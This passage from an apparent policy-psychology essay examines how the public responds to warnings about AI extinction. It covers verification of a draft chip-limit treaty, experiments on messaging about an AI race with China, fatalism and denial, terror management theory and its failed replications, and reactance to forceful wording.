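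Inspectors could enforce such limits because training an advanced system takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips to see whether their owners were training new systems or only running existing ones.

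More efficient methods are the main threat to this scheme. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a project that needs 1,000 chips now would need about 37 in three years and 12 in four, few enough to escape the monitoring. The draft therefore also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence, and proposes checking compliance through intelligence work and interviews with researchers. Research is much harder to detect than a building full of chips, so this ban is probably the draft's weakest part, although perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

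So the claim that nobody could check an agreement looks too strong today, but it may become more accurate the longer an agreement is delayed. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that restraint could become politically harder as businesses, armies and private users come to depend on more capable AI. Scher and colleagues concede that no government yet has the will to adopt their plan.

### Experiments on race messages

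Few researchers have tested whether talk of a race changes what people believe about cooperation. GovAI, a research group then at Oxford, published an early test in January 2019, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Some Americans read a short article arguing that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, with a quotation from either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking. The articles mostly changed little, but agreement that the country should invest more in military AI was 27% lower among those who read the article with Musk's warning.

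Hawking's version gave the same warning of war but didn't have the same effect, so the exception may be due to chance or to Musk. The experiment also can't show the effect of race talk by itself, because everyone in it, including the people who read no article, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning.

A later and much smaller experiment used a more frightening story. The experimenter asked 42 members of an online group, many of them probably familiar with AI risk, how likely the United States and China were to cooperate on AI in the next 100 years. About half first imagined being the American president in a scenario where a Chinese AI system is rapidly improving itself, China is about to give the system control of the Chinese military, and advisers unanimously recommend an immediate strike.

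| Event in the next 100 years | No scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to develop biological or chemical weapons with AI | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspection of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| Robust pause in AI development by both countries | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research in a joint, monitored project | 13% | 20% |

A combined test of the four differences gave p = 0.040, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about 4% of the time. This evidence is weak, and it is weaker still if the test treated the four answers as independent, because people who expect one agreement tend to expect the others. It is also unclear whether people who imagined a crisis became more hopeful about cooperation because they were afraid or because they had thought about the subject for longer.

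Of those who read the scenario, 38% authorised the strike. That is about eight people, so the true share among similar readers could be roughly 20% to 60%. Even so, it shows a risk that frightening people with a rival will lead them to see the rival as the danger and attacking it as the remedy. The scenario encouraged this by mentioning no option except a strike.

Two further experiments, with 39 and 40 Americans, found no significant change in support for international cooperation. One led people through questions about whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligence, until most concluded that they would trust nobody. The other reused the crisis. With about 20 people in each group, though, the experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Support was also high from the start, averaging between 5.6 and 6.1 out of 7 for a joint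 project over a race, which left little room for an increase. In the crisis experiment, 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorised the strike, although their attitudes to cooperation hardly differed.

These two experiments measured whether people wanted cooperation, whereas the one with 42 people measured whether they expected it. Race claims act on what people expect, so a null result on wanting cooperation is only weak evidence about their effect. No larger experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested the race claim. *International Competition and Technological Preferences* (Zhang and Zu) describes a planned survey of 2,200 people each in the United States and China, but about using technology that a rival country owns. The 199 Americans in its pilot were less willing to encourage the use of an advanced technology if it came from a competitor than if it came from the United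 States.

### What changed in 2026

In January 2026, Amodei described humanity as entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On 28 July he joined more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in signing a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems do themselves. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the means to slow down if necessary and did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

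Amodei did not necessarily contradict himself, since a person can think both that powerful AI is bound to come and that people can choose how fast. But the statement weakened the inevitability claim for the public, because some of the people best placed to know now said that the pace was a choice. It did less to weaken the other claims. Axios reported that the signatories acknowledged that no single company could risk stopping. By asking for tools, they also implied that the existing ones weren't good enough.

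Amodei's September essay, which two of his rivals endorsed, went further and asked for a slowdown. The Associated Press then reported that President Trump had refused to slow AI, and Reuters reported that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on the subject. An American reader who followed this news had new reason to think that the companies might accept a slowdown and that China might discuss one, but strong reason to doubt that the US government would impose one.

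Some informed observers became more hopeful. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the July statement noticeably increased his hope that humanity would survive. No poll seems to show whether the wider public changed its mind about what is possible. The closest is a CBS News poll in which most Americans, including most Democrats and independents, doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI. Republicans were divided. But a single poll can't measure a change in opinion, and people who expect the government to fail at regulating everyday AI can still expect it to act against a threat to everyone's life.

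Pollsters could adapt a question from GovAI, which asked Americans how likely the United States and China were to cooperate on several problems with AI. The average answers ranged from 40% for preventing intrusive surveillance to 48% for making AI systems share human values. Asking about a mutual slowdown in the same words every few months would show whether people's expectations change when company heads or presidents speak.

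## Avoidance, denial and fatalism

Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone and that nobody can prevent this has little reason to answer an email about a treaty. Writers on fear appeals often count giving up as a form of fear control, along with avoiding warnings, playing down the danger and ridiculing the people who give the warnings. Researchers need different questions to detect each of these four responses, and campaigners need a different reply to each.

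### Four ways of managing fear

Avoidance is the simplest of the three responses. A person skips the articles, changes the subject at dinner or mutes the friend who keeps posting about AI. Researchers can ask people whether they try not to think about a subject, but behaviour is better evidence because avoidance can be unconscious, as Witte conceded. An experimenter can offer readers a link to more information and count how many open it, or track their eyes to see whether they look away from a picture. Any one person may leave the link unopened because they are busy or have already read enough about AI. But if the experimenter randomly gives people a mild or a frightening warning, and fewer of those who got the frightening one open the link, fear is the likely reason.

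Other people read the whole warning and then play down the danger. When the danger is extinction, they have to judge it less likely or further away, for instance by deciding that superintelligence is a century off. Researchers measure this by asking how likely the harm seems. A low answer alone does not show denial, since many people think extinction from AI is unlikely because they find the arguments weak. Denial in Witte's sense is disbelief caused by fear. If a more frightening version of the same warning made people rate the danger as less likely, that would be evidence of denial.

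Ridicule moves attention from the danger to the person describing it. To measure this, researchers ask readers whether a message was exaggerated, manipulative or silly, or they classify readers' comments. Campaigners on AI sometimes invite ridicule. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that the danger did not look very different from *Terminator*, according to CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026). But dismissing a speaker is not always a way of managing fear. A reader who suspects a chief executive of hyping his own product may be judging him sensibly. To separate the two, researchers could attribute the same text to a scientist with no stake in the industry and see whether the ratings improve.

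Fatalism is the hardest of the three to fit into Witte's model. Researchers can measure it by asking people whether they agree with a statement such as "Whatever governments do, AI will end up out of control". But in the model, frightened people turn to fear control because they doubt the remedy, so agreement could be a cause of fear control or a result of it. Researchers who ask only after people have read a warning can't tell whether it made them hopeless or they already were. They have to ask beforehand as well, or compare the readers with people who read no warning.

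### Accepting the danger and rejecting it

Suppose a man and his neighbour both delete an email about an AI treaty. He thinks superintelligence is science fiction, while she thinks it will kill her children and that no treaty will come in time. A campaigner who counts only replies would treat them alike, but he denies the threat, while she accepts it and rejects the remedy. A better argument that extinction is possible might persuade him, but it would only depress her. She might get some hope from evidence that rival countries have kept earlier arms agreements, which would not address his doubts.

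Climate researchers make the same distinction. *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) lists 12 arguments that, unlike denial, accept climate change but justify doing little about it. It groups them by which of four questions the speaker answers with a no: whether acting is our responsibility, whether large changes are necessary, whether the benefits justify the costs, and whether success is still possible. The last group, "surrender", contains two arguments. One is that societies are incapable of changing so much, which resembles the claim that AI is inevitable. The other, which the paper calls doomism, is that any action is too little, too late. A doomist about AI might say that the companies are already too close to superintelligence for a law to matter.

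Lamb and colleagues drew up a first list of arguments from their own expertise and refined it with written testimony to the Massachusetts legislature from 2013 to 2018 and media from Germany, Britain, Norway and the United States. This method can show that people make these arguments but, as Lamb and colleagues acknowledge, not how many people believe them or how they affect an audience. Lamb and colleagues do write that doomist statements can leave people in paralysing shock and resignation, but they cite only an editorial for this. Critics have also objected that the list doesn't take enough account of who is speaking and where. That matters for fatalism, because "it's too late" can be a lobbyist's tactic or a frightened person's sincere belief.

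### What fatalism does to concerned people

The best evidence that fatalism discourages action comes from two international surveys on climate change, covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who saw climate change as dangerous were more likely to have changed their behaviour and more willing to pay to address it. People who thought it unstoppable were less likely to have changed their behaviour and less willing to pay. Fatalism also affected, and apparently weakened, the link between seeing the danger and acting on it, so it seems to have held back even people who were worried.

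Since the surveys measured belief and action at the same time, people's actions could also have influenced their beliefs. Someone who has done nothing about climate change may find it comfortable to think that nothing would have helped. Climate actions also differ from those AI warnings call for. People can fly less or insulate their houses without anyone's agreement, and they can see themselves doing it, but they can't do anything similar at home about superintelligence.

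Partial success also means something different for climate change and for extinction from AI. Someone who thinks some warming is now unstoppable can still prevent further warming and so reduce the harm. Extinction has no milder version, but a pessimist about AI can still work to make it less likely. Lowering the chance of extinction from 90% to 89% saves as many lives in expectation as lowering it from 2% to 1%. Only someone who is completely certain of the outcome, or certain that nothing people do could change its probability, has no reason to act.

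*Climate Catastrophe*, an experiment from Victoria University of Wellington, comes closer to the political case. Participants read a more or less frightening message about the impacts of climate change, with or without specific advice on what to do. The advice raised their intentions to take collective action, such as joining a protest or signing a petition, but did not significantly raise their intentions to save energy at home. The more frightening message had no overall effect on either. These results support suggesting collective action in messages about a shared danger. But the experiment measured only intentions, and far more people intend to protest than actually protest.

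### Why so few people act on AI

*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a self-published essay by SmarterArticles, contrasts widespread fear of AI with how little people have done about it. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. In February 2026, about 300 people marched through London in what the campaign group PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest so far. The essay argues that people who really believed AI was likely to destroy humanity would have signed petitions by the million and voted on the issue.

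The comparison is unfair in several ways. It sets a poll of Americans against a march in Britain that took place more than six months before the warnings of September 2026. A head count of marchers also leaves out people who gave money or wrote letters instead, and most people who hold a political opinion never march for it. The gap is still large, and it has four plausible explanations. Each would produce a different pattern among people who call extinction likely.

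| Explanation | What these people would say | What might get more of them to act |
|---|---|---|
| Fatalism | Nobody can prevent it | Evidence that a policy could pass and would work |
| Shallow agreement | Different things when the pollster changes the question or asks again later | Little, until they have thought about it more |
| Low issue salience | The same thing each time, but other problems matter more | A nearer danger, or an election that turns on AI |
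| Leaving it to others | It is preventable, and other people are dealing with it | Learning how few others are doing anything |

Americans' low opinion of their government is consistent with fatalism about AI. In May 2026, two-thirds thought that US policy would certainly or probably not ensure the appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a Fox News poll in which 36% were confident that the government could regulate AI properly, down from 39% in 2023. The three-point drop could easily be chance, so the poll is better evidence of lasting distrust than of growing despair. People can also doubt that the government will act without thinking that it can't. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026),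 65% said that the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, which suggests that they don't think regulation is useless. A proper test of fatalism would ask people who expect a catastrophe whether anyone could still prevent it, but no published poll seems to have done so.

The case that this agreement is shallow rests on how much the answers change with the wording. The Argument's stricter question in June 2026 got 27%, about half of YouGov's figure. The political pattern also reverses. When another YouGov survey asked whether "a technology" would end the human race, 46% of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37% of Republicans. But 58% of Republicans were extremely or very concerned about AI eventually taking control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters, according to Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*. Losing control and dying out are different outcomes,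 so a person can consistently fear one more than the other. But many respondents may be reacting to words such as "control" without any settled view of what AI will do.

Open-ended questions are a useful check because people have to bring up the danger themselves. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), 330 Americans, chosen to match the population, described their fears about AI. Their answers included 144 mentions of fewer jobs and 49 of AI becoming uncontrollable, so at most 15% of participants raised loss of control. Extinction did not appear as a separate theme, though the researchers reported only themes that at least ten people mentioned. This suggests that in 2025 many people who would have agreed with a pollster about extinction were not already thinking about it. More of them probably think about it now, after the headlines of September 2026.

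Salience has the most direct support. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published in October, 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. That put it 11th of 16 issues, far behind the economy at 84% but slightly ahead of the environment and climate at 41%. In June, 6% put AI among their top two issues. Much of the difference probably comes from how the questions were asked, since a voter can call all 16 issues very important but can choose only two top issues.

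Low salience may partly restate the puzzle of why someone who expects AI to kill everyone ranks it below the price of food. Fatalism could be the reason, because people may name the problems they think politicians can fix. Both explanations can therefore be true of the same person. If a campaigner raises the salience of extinction without offering a remedy, it may soon drop down the list again.

The claim that people are leaving the work to others rests mostly on theory. Self-interest favours letting others campaign for a pause, but the same is true of every collective cause, and many draw far larger crowds, so self-interest can't by itself explain why so few people act on AI. Most Americans don't seem to be relying on the government either, given how many doubt that it will act. Some may be relying on the companies' own safety researchers or on campaigners, and pollsters could ask them.

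Americans do act against AI when the target is nearby. In March 2026, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). Data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in the November elections, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Several candidates, including Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, had made them central to their campaigns.

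This counts against the idea that Americans feel helpless about AI in general, but it does not settle which of the four explanations applies to extinction. A data centre is easy to picture and affects people's bills, which makes it more salient. Local officials can refuse a permit, so residents have a way to stop it. A town is small enough for one more angry voter to be noticeable. People who oppose a data centre over its water use may have no view about superintelligence, and a campaigner who counted them as supporters of a pause would be misreading them.

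### Reports of despair

Most evidence about despair over AI is anecdotal and comes from therapists. In The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, says she has never seen an existential threat like this in her career. The sociologist Sherry Turkle compares despair over AI to depression over climate change, in which people sense that something is badly wrong but feel that acting would be futile. Her description closely resembles fatalism, though she gives no figures.

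Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي* (2026) reports that Rachel Wood, a therapist who studies the psychological effects of technology, asked psychologists at a workshop in Oregon whether their clients raised existential worries about AI, and about half said yes. It also describes a 32-year-old mother of three in New Hampshire who has obsessive-compulsive disorder. After reading the latest predictions of doom and learning that people use AI to make sexual images of others without consent, she thought about AI almost constantly for days, which she compared to having a thorn in her shoe.

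"Existential" has several meanings in these reports, so a therapist can accurately report a surge of existential anxiety among clients who have hardly thought about extinction. Wood's clients often grieve over how fast the world is changing and ask what value they still have. Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial* (2026) quotes a psychiatrist, Tracy Foose, on her "existential terror" about companies that can copy her face and voice. In the same article, Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford University's AI Index, says that most distress about AI concerns more immediate problems than superintelligence. Harvey Lieberman, a psychologist in New York, most often hears a fear of becoming useless, according to Mediafax's *Munca în era AI*.

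Surveys have the same limitation. *Survey* (Boston 25 News) cites a 2026 report in which about one in four Americans named AI as a source of anxiety, but the report came from Thriveworks, a company that sells therapy. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) describes a May survey by Elon University in which 64% agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. The only other option was that AI would help people find greater purpose, so anyone who expected little change had to pick a side. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. These figures show widespread unease about work and meaning, but none measures hopelessness about a catastrophe.

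There is even less evidence that people are changing their lives because they expect a catastrophe. SmarterArticles reports that Coxon told the BBC some colleagues had looked at rural property, but this is one man's account of a few people in an unusual profession. No survey seems to have counted the students or workers who have dropped a plan because they expect a catastrophe rather than because they fear unemployment.

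Despair in a few people does not show that warnings fail on average. Therapists see the people a warning has hurt most, and rarely those it has moved to write to a senator. Suppose a warning reaches 100,000 people, drives 100 to despair and leads 500 to write who otherwise wouldn't have. Local therapists would notice a wave of new clients, but the warning would also have produced five letters for every person it harmed. The health experiments are consistent with this, since no category of fear appeal backfired on average. But those averages leave out distress, so they can't show that nobody despaired. A campaigner who accepts the trade-off still has some responsibility to the 100 people harmed, some of whom, like the woman in New Hampshire, were ill before they read anything about AI.

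Therapists and campaigners also want different things from a frightened person. Jenny Matthews, a therapist whom CBS News interviewed after the September warnings, advises anxious people to limit how much they read about AI and to put their energy into what they can control until there is "more concrete, undeniable information". This is sensible advice for a client who can't sleep, but in Witte's terms it also recommends fear control, and a warning about extinction has to come before the evidence is undeniable. The Week quotes advice from The New York Times to do what you can "in your own life or in public life", which allows for both aims.

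## Reminders of death

Anyone who reads that AI may kill everyone is also reminded that they may die themselves. Terror management theory suggests why this could put people off. Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed it in 1986, building on the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. They argued that people are terrified by the knowledge that they will die, and keep the terror down by believing that their cultural worldview, a shared picture of what makes life worthwhile, is right. They also keep it down by believing that they live up to that worldview's standards, which gives them self-esteem.

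A worldview can include a belief in literal immortality, as religions with an afterlife do. It can also give people symbolic immortality, the thought that their children, country or work will outlast them. A retired teacher who doesn't believe in heaven may still take comfort in her grandchildren and former pupils.

Mortality salience is the state of having been reminded of one's own death. According to terror management theory, people respond to such a reminder in two stages. First they push the thought away, for instance by telling themselves that they are healthy and have decades left. Some minutes later, when they are no longer consciously thinking about death, they defend their worldview more fiercely and look for ways to feel good about themselves. A patriot might then be harsher than usual towards a critic of her country, even though the criticism has nothing to do with death.

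### A standard experiment

Researchers usually test this with a writing task. They ask half of the participants, chosen at random, to describe the emotions they feel when they think about their own death, and what they think will happen to them as they physically die. The other half answer the same questions about dental pain, which is unpleasant but not fatal. Everyone then does something unrelated for a few minutes, such as reading an article about a hotel, so that the thought of death can fade.

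The researchers measure worldview defence by having American participants read one essay that praises the United States and one that criticises it, then rate the writers. Suppose people who wrote about dental pain give the favourable writer 6 out of 9 and the critical writer 4, while people who wrote about death give them 7 and 3. The gap is two points in the first group and four in the second, so the reminder of death has added two points of worldview defence.

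Some researchers also check whether death is still on people's minds. They ask people to complete words such as COFF_ _, which can become "coffee" or "coffin", and count the death-related answers.

### The case against "everyone dies"

Trippenbach and colleagues rely partly on this theory when they advise campaigners not to lead with extinction. They argue that people who are reminded of death protect their self-esteem and existing worldview, and so play down, avoid or reject whatever reminded them. A slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would therefore catch the public's attention, but most people would then dismiss it. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging with it".

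They infer this from the theory and did not test it. Extinction came last in their ranking of messages, but they measured neither thoughts of death nor worldview defence, so the ranking can't show that fear of death was the reason.

The theory also doesn't clearly predict what they say it does. Pushing away a thought of death could make people dismiss a warning, but that is supposed to be the short first stage. In the longer second stage, people defend what they already believed. Someone who thinks technology always brings progress might become more hostile to a warning about AI, while someone who thinks Silicon Valley is reckless, or that machines should never replace people, might become more receptive. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI firms, so many could be in the more receptive group. The theory would then predict that warnings divide the public, not that most people dismiss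 them.

Some of Trippenbach and colleagues' evidence is awkward for their argument. They report that online searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news stories about suicides linked to AI. They recommend telling such stories because parents can easily imagine losing a child, but these stories are also about death. A stranger's death may be easier to face than one's own, though the stories seem to move parents because they think of their own children.

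People who work on AI safety are another awkward case, because warnings of mortal danger moved many of them to act. Trippenbach and colleagues treat them as psychologically unusual. It may matter more that many of them, unlike most of the public, had skills and jobs that let them do something about the danger.

### Whether the effect is real

The evidence for the theory looked strong for a long time. Brian Burke and two colleagues pooled the published experiments in 2010 and found an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, nearly three times the average effect of a fear appeal.

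Small studies can produce an average like that even when the true effect is much smaller. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Registered Replication Report* that the first test, from 1989, had 32 participants and that later samples were as small as 17. With 32 people split into two equal groups, a difference must be at least about 0.7 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals publish mainly significant results, readers will mostly see effects of 0.7 or more, however small the real one is.

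The largest attempt to repeat a standard experiment found almost no effect. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) reports data from more than 2,200 people at 21 American laboratories, using the essay design from a 1994 study by Greenberg, Pyszczynski, Solomon and two others. About half the laboratories designed their own version from the published description. The rest followed a procedure worked out with several of the original researchers, in case the experiment needed expertise that the article left out. Neither group found the effect. The paper published in 2022 gives an average effect size of 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

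Pyszczynski and two colleagues, who defend the theory, objected that the team had included laboratories with fewer participants than its plan required. They reported that the effect appeared when they left those laboratories out. In response, a group of statisticians reanalysed the data under every rule that either side had proposed for whom to include. Most of their analyses gave evidence against the effect, according to Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*.

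One of the original authors also objected to the timing, saying he would not have run the study between September 2016 and May 2017, the months around Donald Trump's election. Klein and colleagues accept that the effect might appear only in certain political climates. The theory could then still be true, but if an election can hide the effect, the effect is a poor basis for predicting how Americans responded to warnings about AI in the autumn of 2026, just before the midterms.

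If the effect exists but is as small as the replication suggests, and all of it turns people against the message, a warning would lower support for an AI pause from 48% to about 45%, or to about 41% at the top of the confidence interval. That would hurt a campaign, but it would not mean that most people dismiss the warning.

A different replication tested an earlier step in the theory. Rife and colleagues had about 3,400 students in 22 laboratories in 11 countries write about death or dental pain and then complete partial words, some of them after a delay. Writing about death brought death to mind only slightly, with those students producing an average of 0.17 more death-related words out of a possible six. They also produced 0.2 more such words immediately than after the delay. If people first push the thought away and it returns later, they should have produced more after the delay. *Implications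 of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, a commentary on the study, describes that sequence as an assumption researchers added after the fact to explain why they often found effects only after a delay.

The students took part from spring 2020 onwards, during the COVID-19 pandemic, when those writing about dental pain may have had death on their minds too. That could have made the difference between the groups smaller than usual, though it wouldn't easily explain why the delay reduced thoughts of death. The study is compatible with the null result in *Many Labs 4* because Rife and colleagues didn't measure worldview defence, and a writing task may make people think of death without changing their other beliefs.

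Researchers have also looked for publication bias in the literature as a whole. *Using P-Curve to Find Evidential Value in the Terror Management Literature* (Benjamin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) concluded that the effect was real but much smaller than people had believed. The same group later assessed between 643 and 825 studies with several methods in *Managing the terror of publication bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025). *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a post on Replication Index, a blog critical of the field, suggested that this review might be "the nail in the coffin" for the theory. Burke himself co-wrote *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis on whether reminders of death make people follow social norms more closely. It called for large preregistered experiments before anyone places more confidence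 in the effect.

*The Politics of Fear* (Jost, Stern and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies of fear and ideology and found that reminders of death moved people slightly towards conservative views, with a correlation between 0.08 and 0.13 (a d of roughly 0.16 to 0.26). Even if that is right, the shift would hardly change opinion on AI extinction, because Trump and Harris voters differed only mildly on the subject in September 2026.

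### Warnings that mention death

The essay experiments measure people's opinions of a critic of America, but campaigners want to know how mentioning death affects a warning. Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis is more useful to them, because people in 89 of its 248 samples read a fear appeal that used the word "death". The researchers tested three predictions drawn from terror management theory.

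Two of the predictions concern self-esteem. If a reminder of death makes people want to feel good about themselves, mentioning death should help a message that recommends something people take pride in, such as getting fit, and hurt one that asks them to give up a source of pride, such as a tan. The third prediction is that messages that mention death work better after a delay, when people have stopped pushing the thought away.

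| Samples | d, message mentions death | d, message doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Action builds self-esteem | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Action removes a source of self-esteem | −0.11 | 0.48 |
| Outcome measured the same day | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Outcome measured 1–14 days later | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Outcome measured more than 14 days later | 0.35 | 0.46 |

Tannenbaum and colleagues report no support for any of the three predictions, because the confidence intervals overlapped. This is a strict test, since two intervals can overlap slightly even when the averages differ significantly. All three differences are in the predicted direction, and two would probably pass a direct test. Comparing −0.11 with 0.48 gives a p-value of about 0.04, and comparing 0.16 with 0.34 gives about 0.02. The second comparison is the closest the data come to supporting Trippenbach and colleagues, since messages that mentioned death did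 about half as well as others on the same day.

This is still weak support. Nobody randomly assigned which messages used the word "death", so those that did may differ in other ways. Many of them were about dangerous driving, a topic on which fear appeals do poorly anyway. Messages that could obviously remind people of death, such as warnings about smoking, counted as not mentioning it if they left out the word, which blurs the comparison. Messages that mentioned death also still persuaded people a little on average, even on the same day.

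A 2005 experiment by Shehryar and Hunt shows the pattern that the theory's defenders describe. People committed to drink-driving moved away from the advice in a message that mentioned death when the researchers waited before measuring their response (d = −1.17), but not when they measured it immediately (d = 0.12). People who weren't committed to drink-driving also moved away from the advice (d = −0.79), although they were measured immediately and had no habit to defend. Each figure comes from only 25 people.

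The people most likely to defend AI in this way are those who take pride in it, such as the engineers who build it or early investors. Most of the public doesn't get its self-esteem from AI, so the part of the theory that best explains how a warning could backfire applies least to the voters whom Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise.

### What extinction takes away

Participants in the writing task imagine their own death in a world that carries on without them, but extinction would end that world too. If everyone died, the retired teacher would lose her grandchildren, her pupils and anyone who might remember her, and only a belief in literal immortality would be left intact.

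If people depend on symbolic immortality to control their fear of death, a warning of extinction should be harder to accept than a warning of their own death. The usual experiments can't test this prediction. The difference should be largest among people who don't believe in an afterlife and who care most about their descendants, their country or their work.

The same attachments could have the opposite effect. A grandmother who can't bear the thought of her grandchildren dying has a reason to disbelieve the warning, but an equally strong reason to act on it. Joining a campaign to save humanity could even raise her self-esteem, which, according to the theory, people want after a reminder of death. Unless the theory's supporters say in advance who they expect to respond in which way, they can explain both denial and activism after the fact. Witte's model suggests one way to predict the response,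 since it implies that the grandmother would act if she trusted the remedy and disbelieve the warning if she didn't.

Researchers could test the prediction without changing the warning. Participants would first say whether they believed in an afterlife. They would then write about either dental pain, their own death in an otherwise unchanged world, or an asteroid that kills everyone. After a short delay, they would all read the same article on the danger from AI, rate how convincing it was, and say whether they would write to their senator about it. If the prediction is right, the asteroid group should find the article less convincing than the group who wrote about their own death, and the difference should come mostly from participants who don't believe in an afterlife.

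The number of people such an experiment needs depends on which account of the literature is right. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.82 between two groups, researchers need about 24 people in each. For an effect of 0.07, they need about 3,200 in each, and several times more to show that believers and non-believers respond differently.

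## Resistance to alarming messages

Some people resist a warning because they resent being told what to do, whether or not it frightens them. The psychologist Jack Brehm described this response, called reactance, in 1966. He argued that the more important a threatened freedom is, the stronger the urge to restore it. People can satisfy that urge by doing what the message forbids, by finding the forbidden thing more attractive or by attacking whoever sent the message. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) cites a study finding that after the United States raised its legal drinking age, drinking increased among the young people the change restricted.

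Witte counted reactance as a form of fear control, but in Brehm's theory even a message that isn't frightening, such as an order to eat less sugar, can cause it.

### Anger and counter-arguing

Researchers can't directly observe reactance, the urge to resist a message, so they look for its signs. James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed in 2005 that it consists of anger mixed with arguments against the message, and that neither alone captures it. In 2013, Stephen Rains pooled later studies and found support for this "intertwined" model.

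*Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, measured reactance with typical questions. People rated four statements about the threat to their freedom, including "The message tried to make a decision for me". They also rated four statements about anger, such as "This message makes me feel irritated", and three about whether their thoughts had been unfavourable, negative or bad. The reactance score was the average of the anger and thought ratings. In *When Visual Communication Backfires*, participants instead typed whatever they had thought while looking at a campaign image. The researchers split the answers into single thoughts, set aside those that expressed feelings, and counted the critical ones.

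Commanding language reliably raises reactance scores. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2026), a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found a correlation of 0.20 between forceful wording and reactance, equivalent to a d of about 0.4. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 health experiments with 10,658 people and also found that forceful wording made people feel their freedom was under threat. The forceful messages typically used "must" or "have to", and the milder ones used "could" or "consider" (Petrova, 2026, *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*). Adding more forceful features to a message did not predict a stronger reaction.

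Reactance is only modestly linked to lower persuasion. In the 2026 meta-analysis, persuasion correlated at −0.23 with anger and −0.18 with negative thoughts. These correlations probably overstate how much reactance reduces persuasion, because people who disagreed with the advice from the start would be both angrier and harder to persuade.

The same meta-analysis found almost no difference in reactance (r = −0.02) between messages about what people gain by following advice and messages about what they lose by ignoring it. Only 12 comparisons tested this, and the messages concerned losses to health, which are smaller than human extinction. Still, the result suggests that readers object more to orders than to bad news. A campaigner could describe human extinction in full and then ask people to consider writing to a senator, instead of telling them they must.

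Ma and colleagues left out messages that ask people to help others, such as appeals to donate organs. A request to support an AI pause is more like those messages than like advice about smoking, so the size of the effect may differ for AI.

### Which freedom an AI warning threatens

Someone who uses a chatbot every day may hear "stop AI" as a threat to take it away. Most proposals for a pause would affect only more powerful future systems, so campaigners can reduce this reaction by saying that existing tools would stay. To reduce reactance in general, Schumpe and Leander similarly advise offering people another way to reach the goal a restriction seems to block. A patient who hopes AI will cure her disease might oppose a ban on superintelligence less if its supporters explained how medical research with narrower systems would continue.

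The limits on chips and research in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would take freedoms away from people who build AI. These people are few, but they include researchers and executives whose cooperation a pause would need. Schumpe and Leander note that reactance is often stronger just before a restriction takes effect than afterwards, so resistance to an AI law might peak while Congress was debating it.

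Warnings can also threaten readers' freedom to make up their own minds. The slogan "everyone dies" presents a disputed prediction as settled. Petrova lists absolute claims and the word "must" among the features researchers use to make a message feel controlling. For a speaker who thinks extinction is likely but uncertain, admitting the uncertainty is therefore more honest and less likely to provoke reactance.

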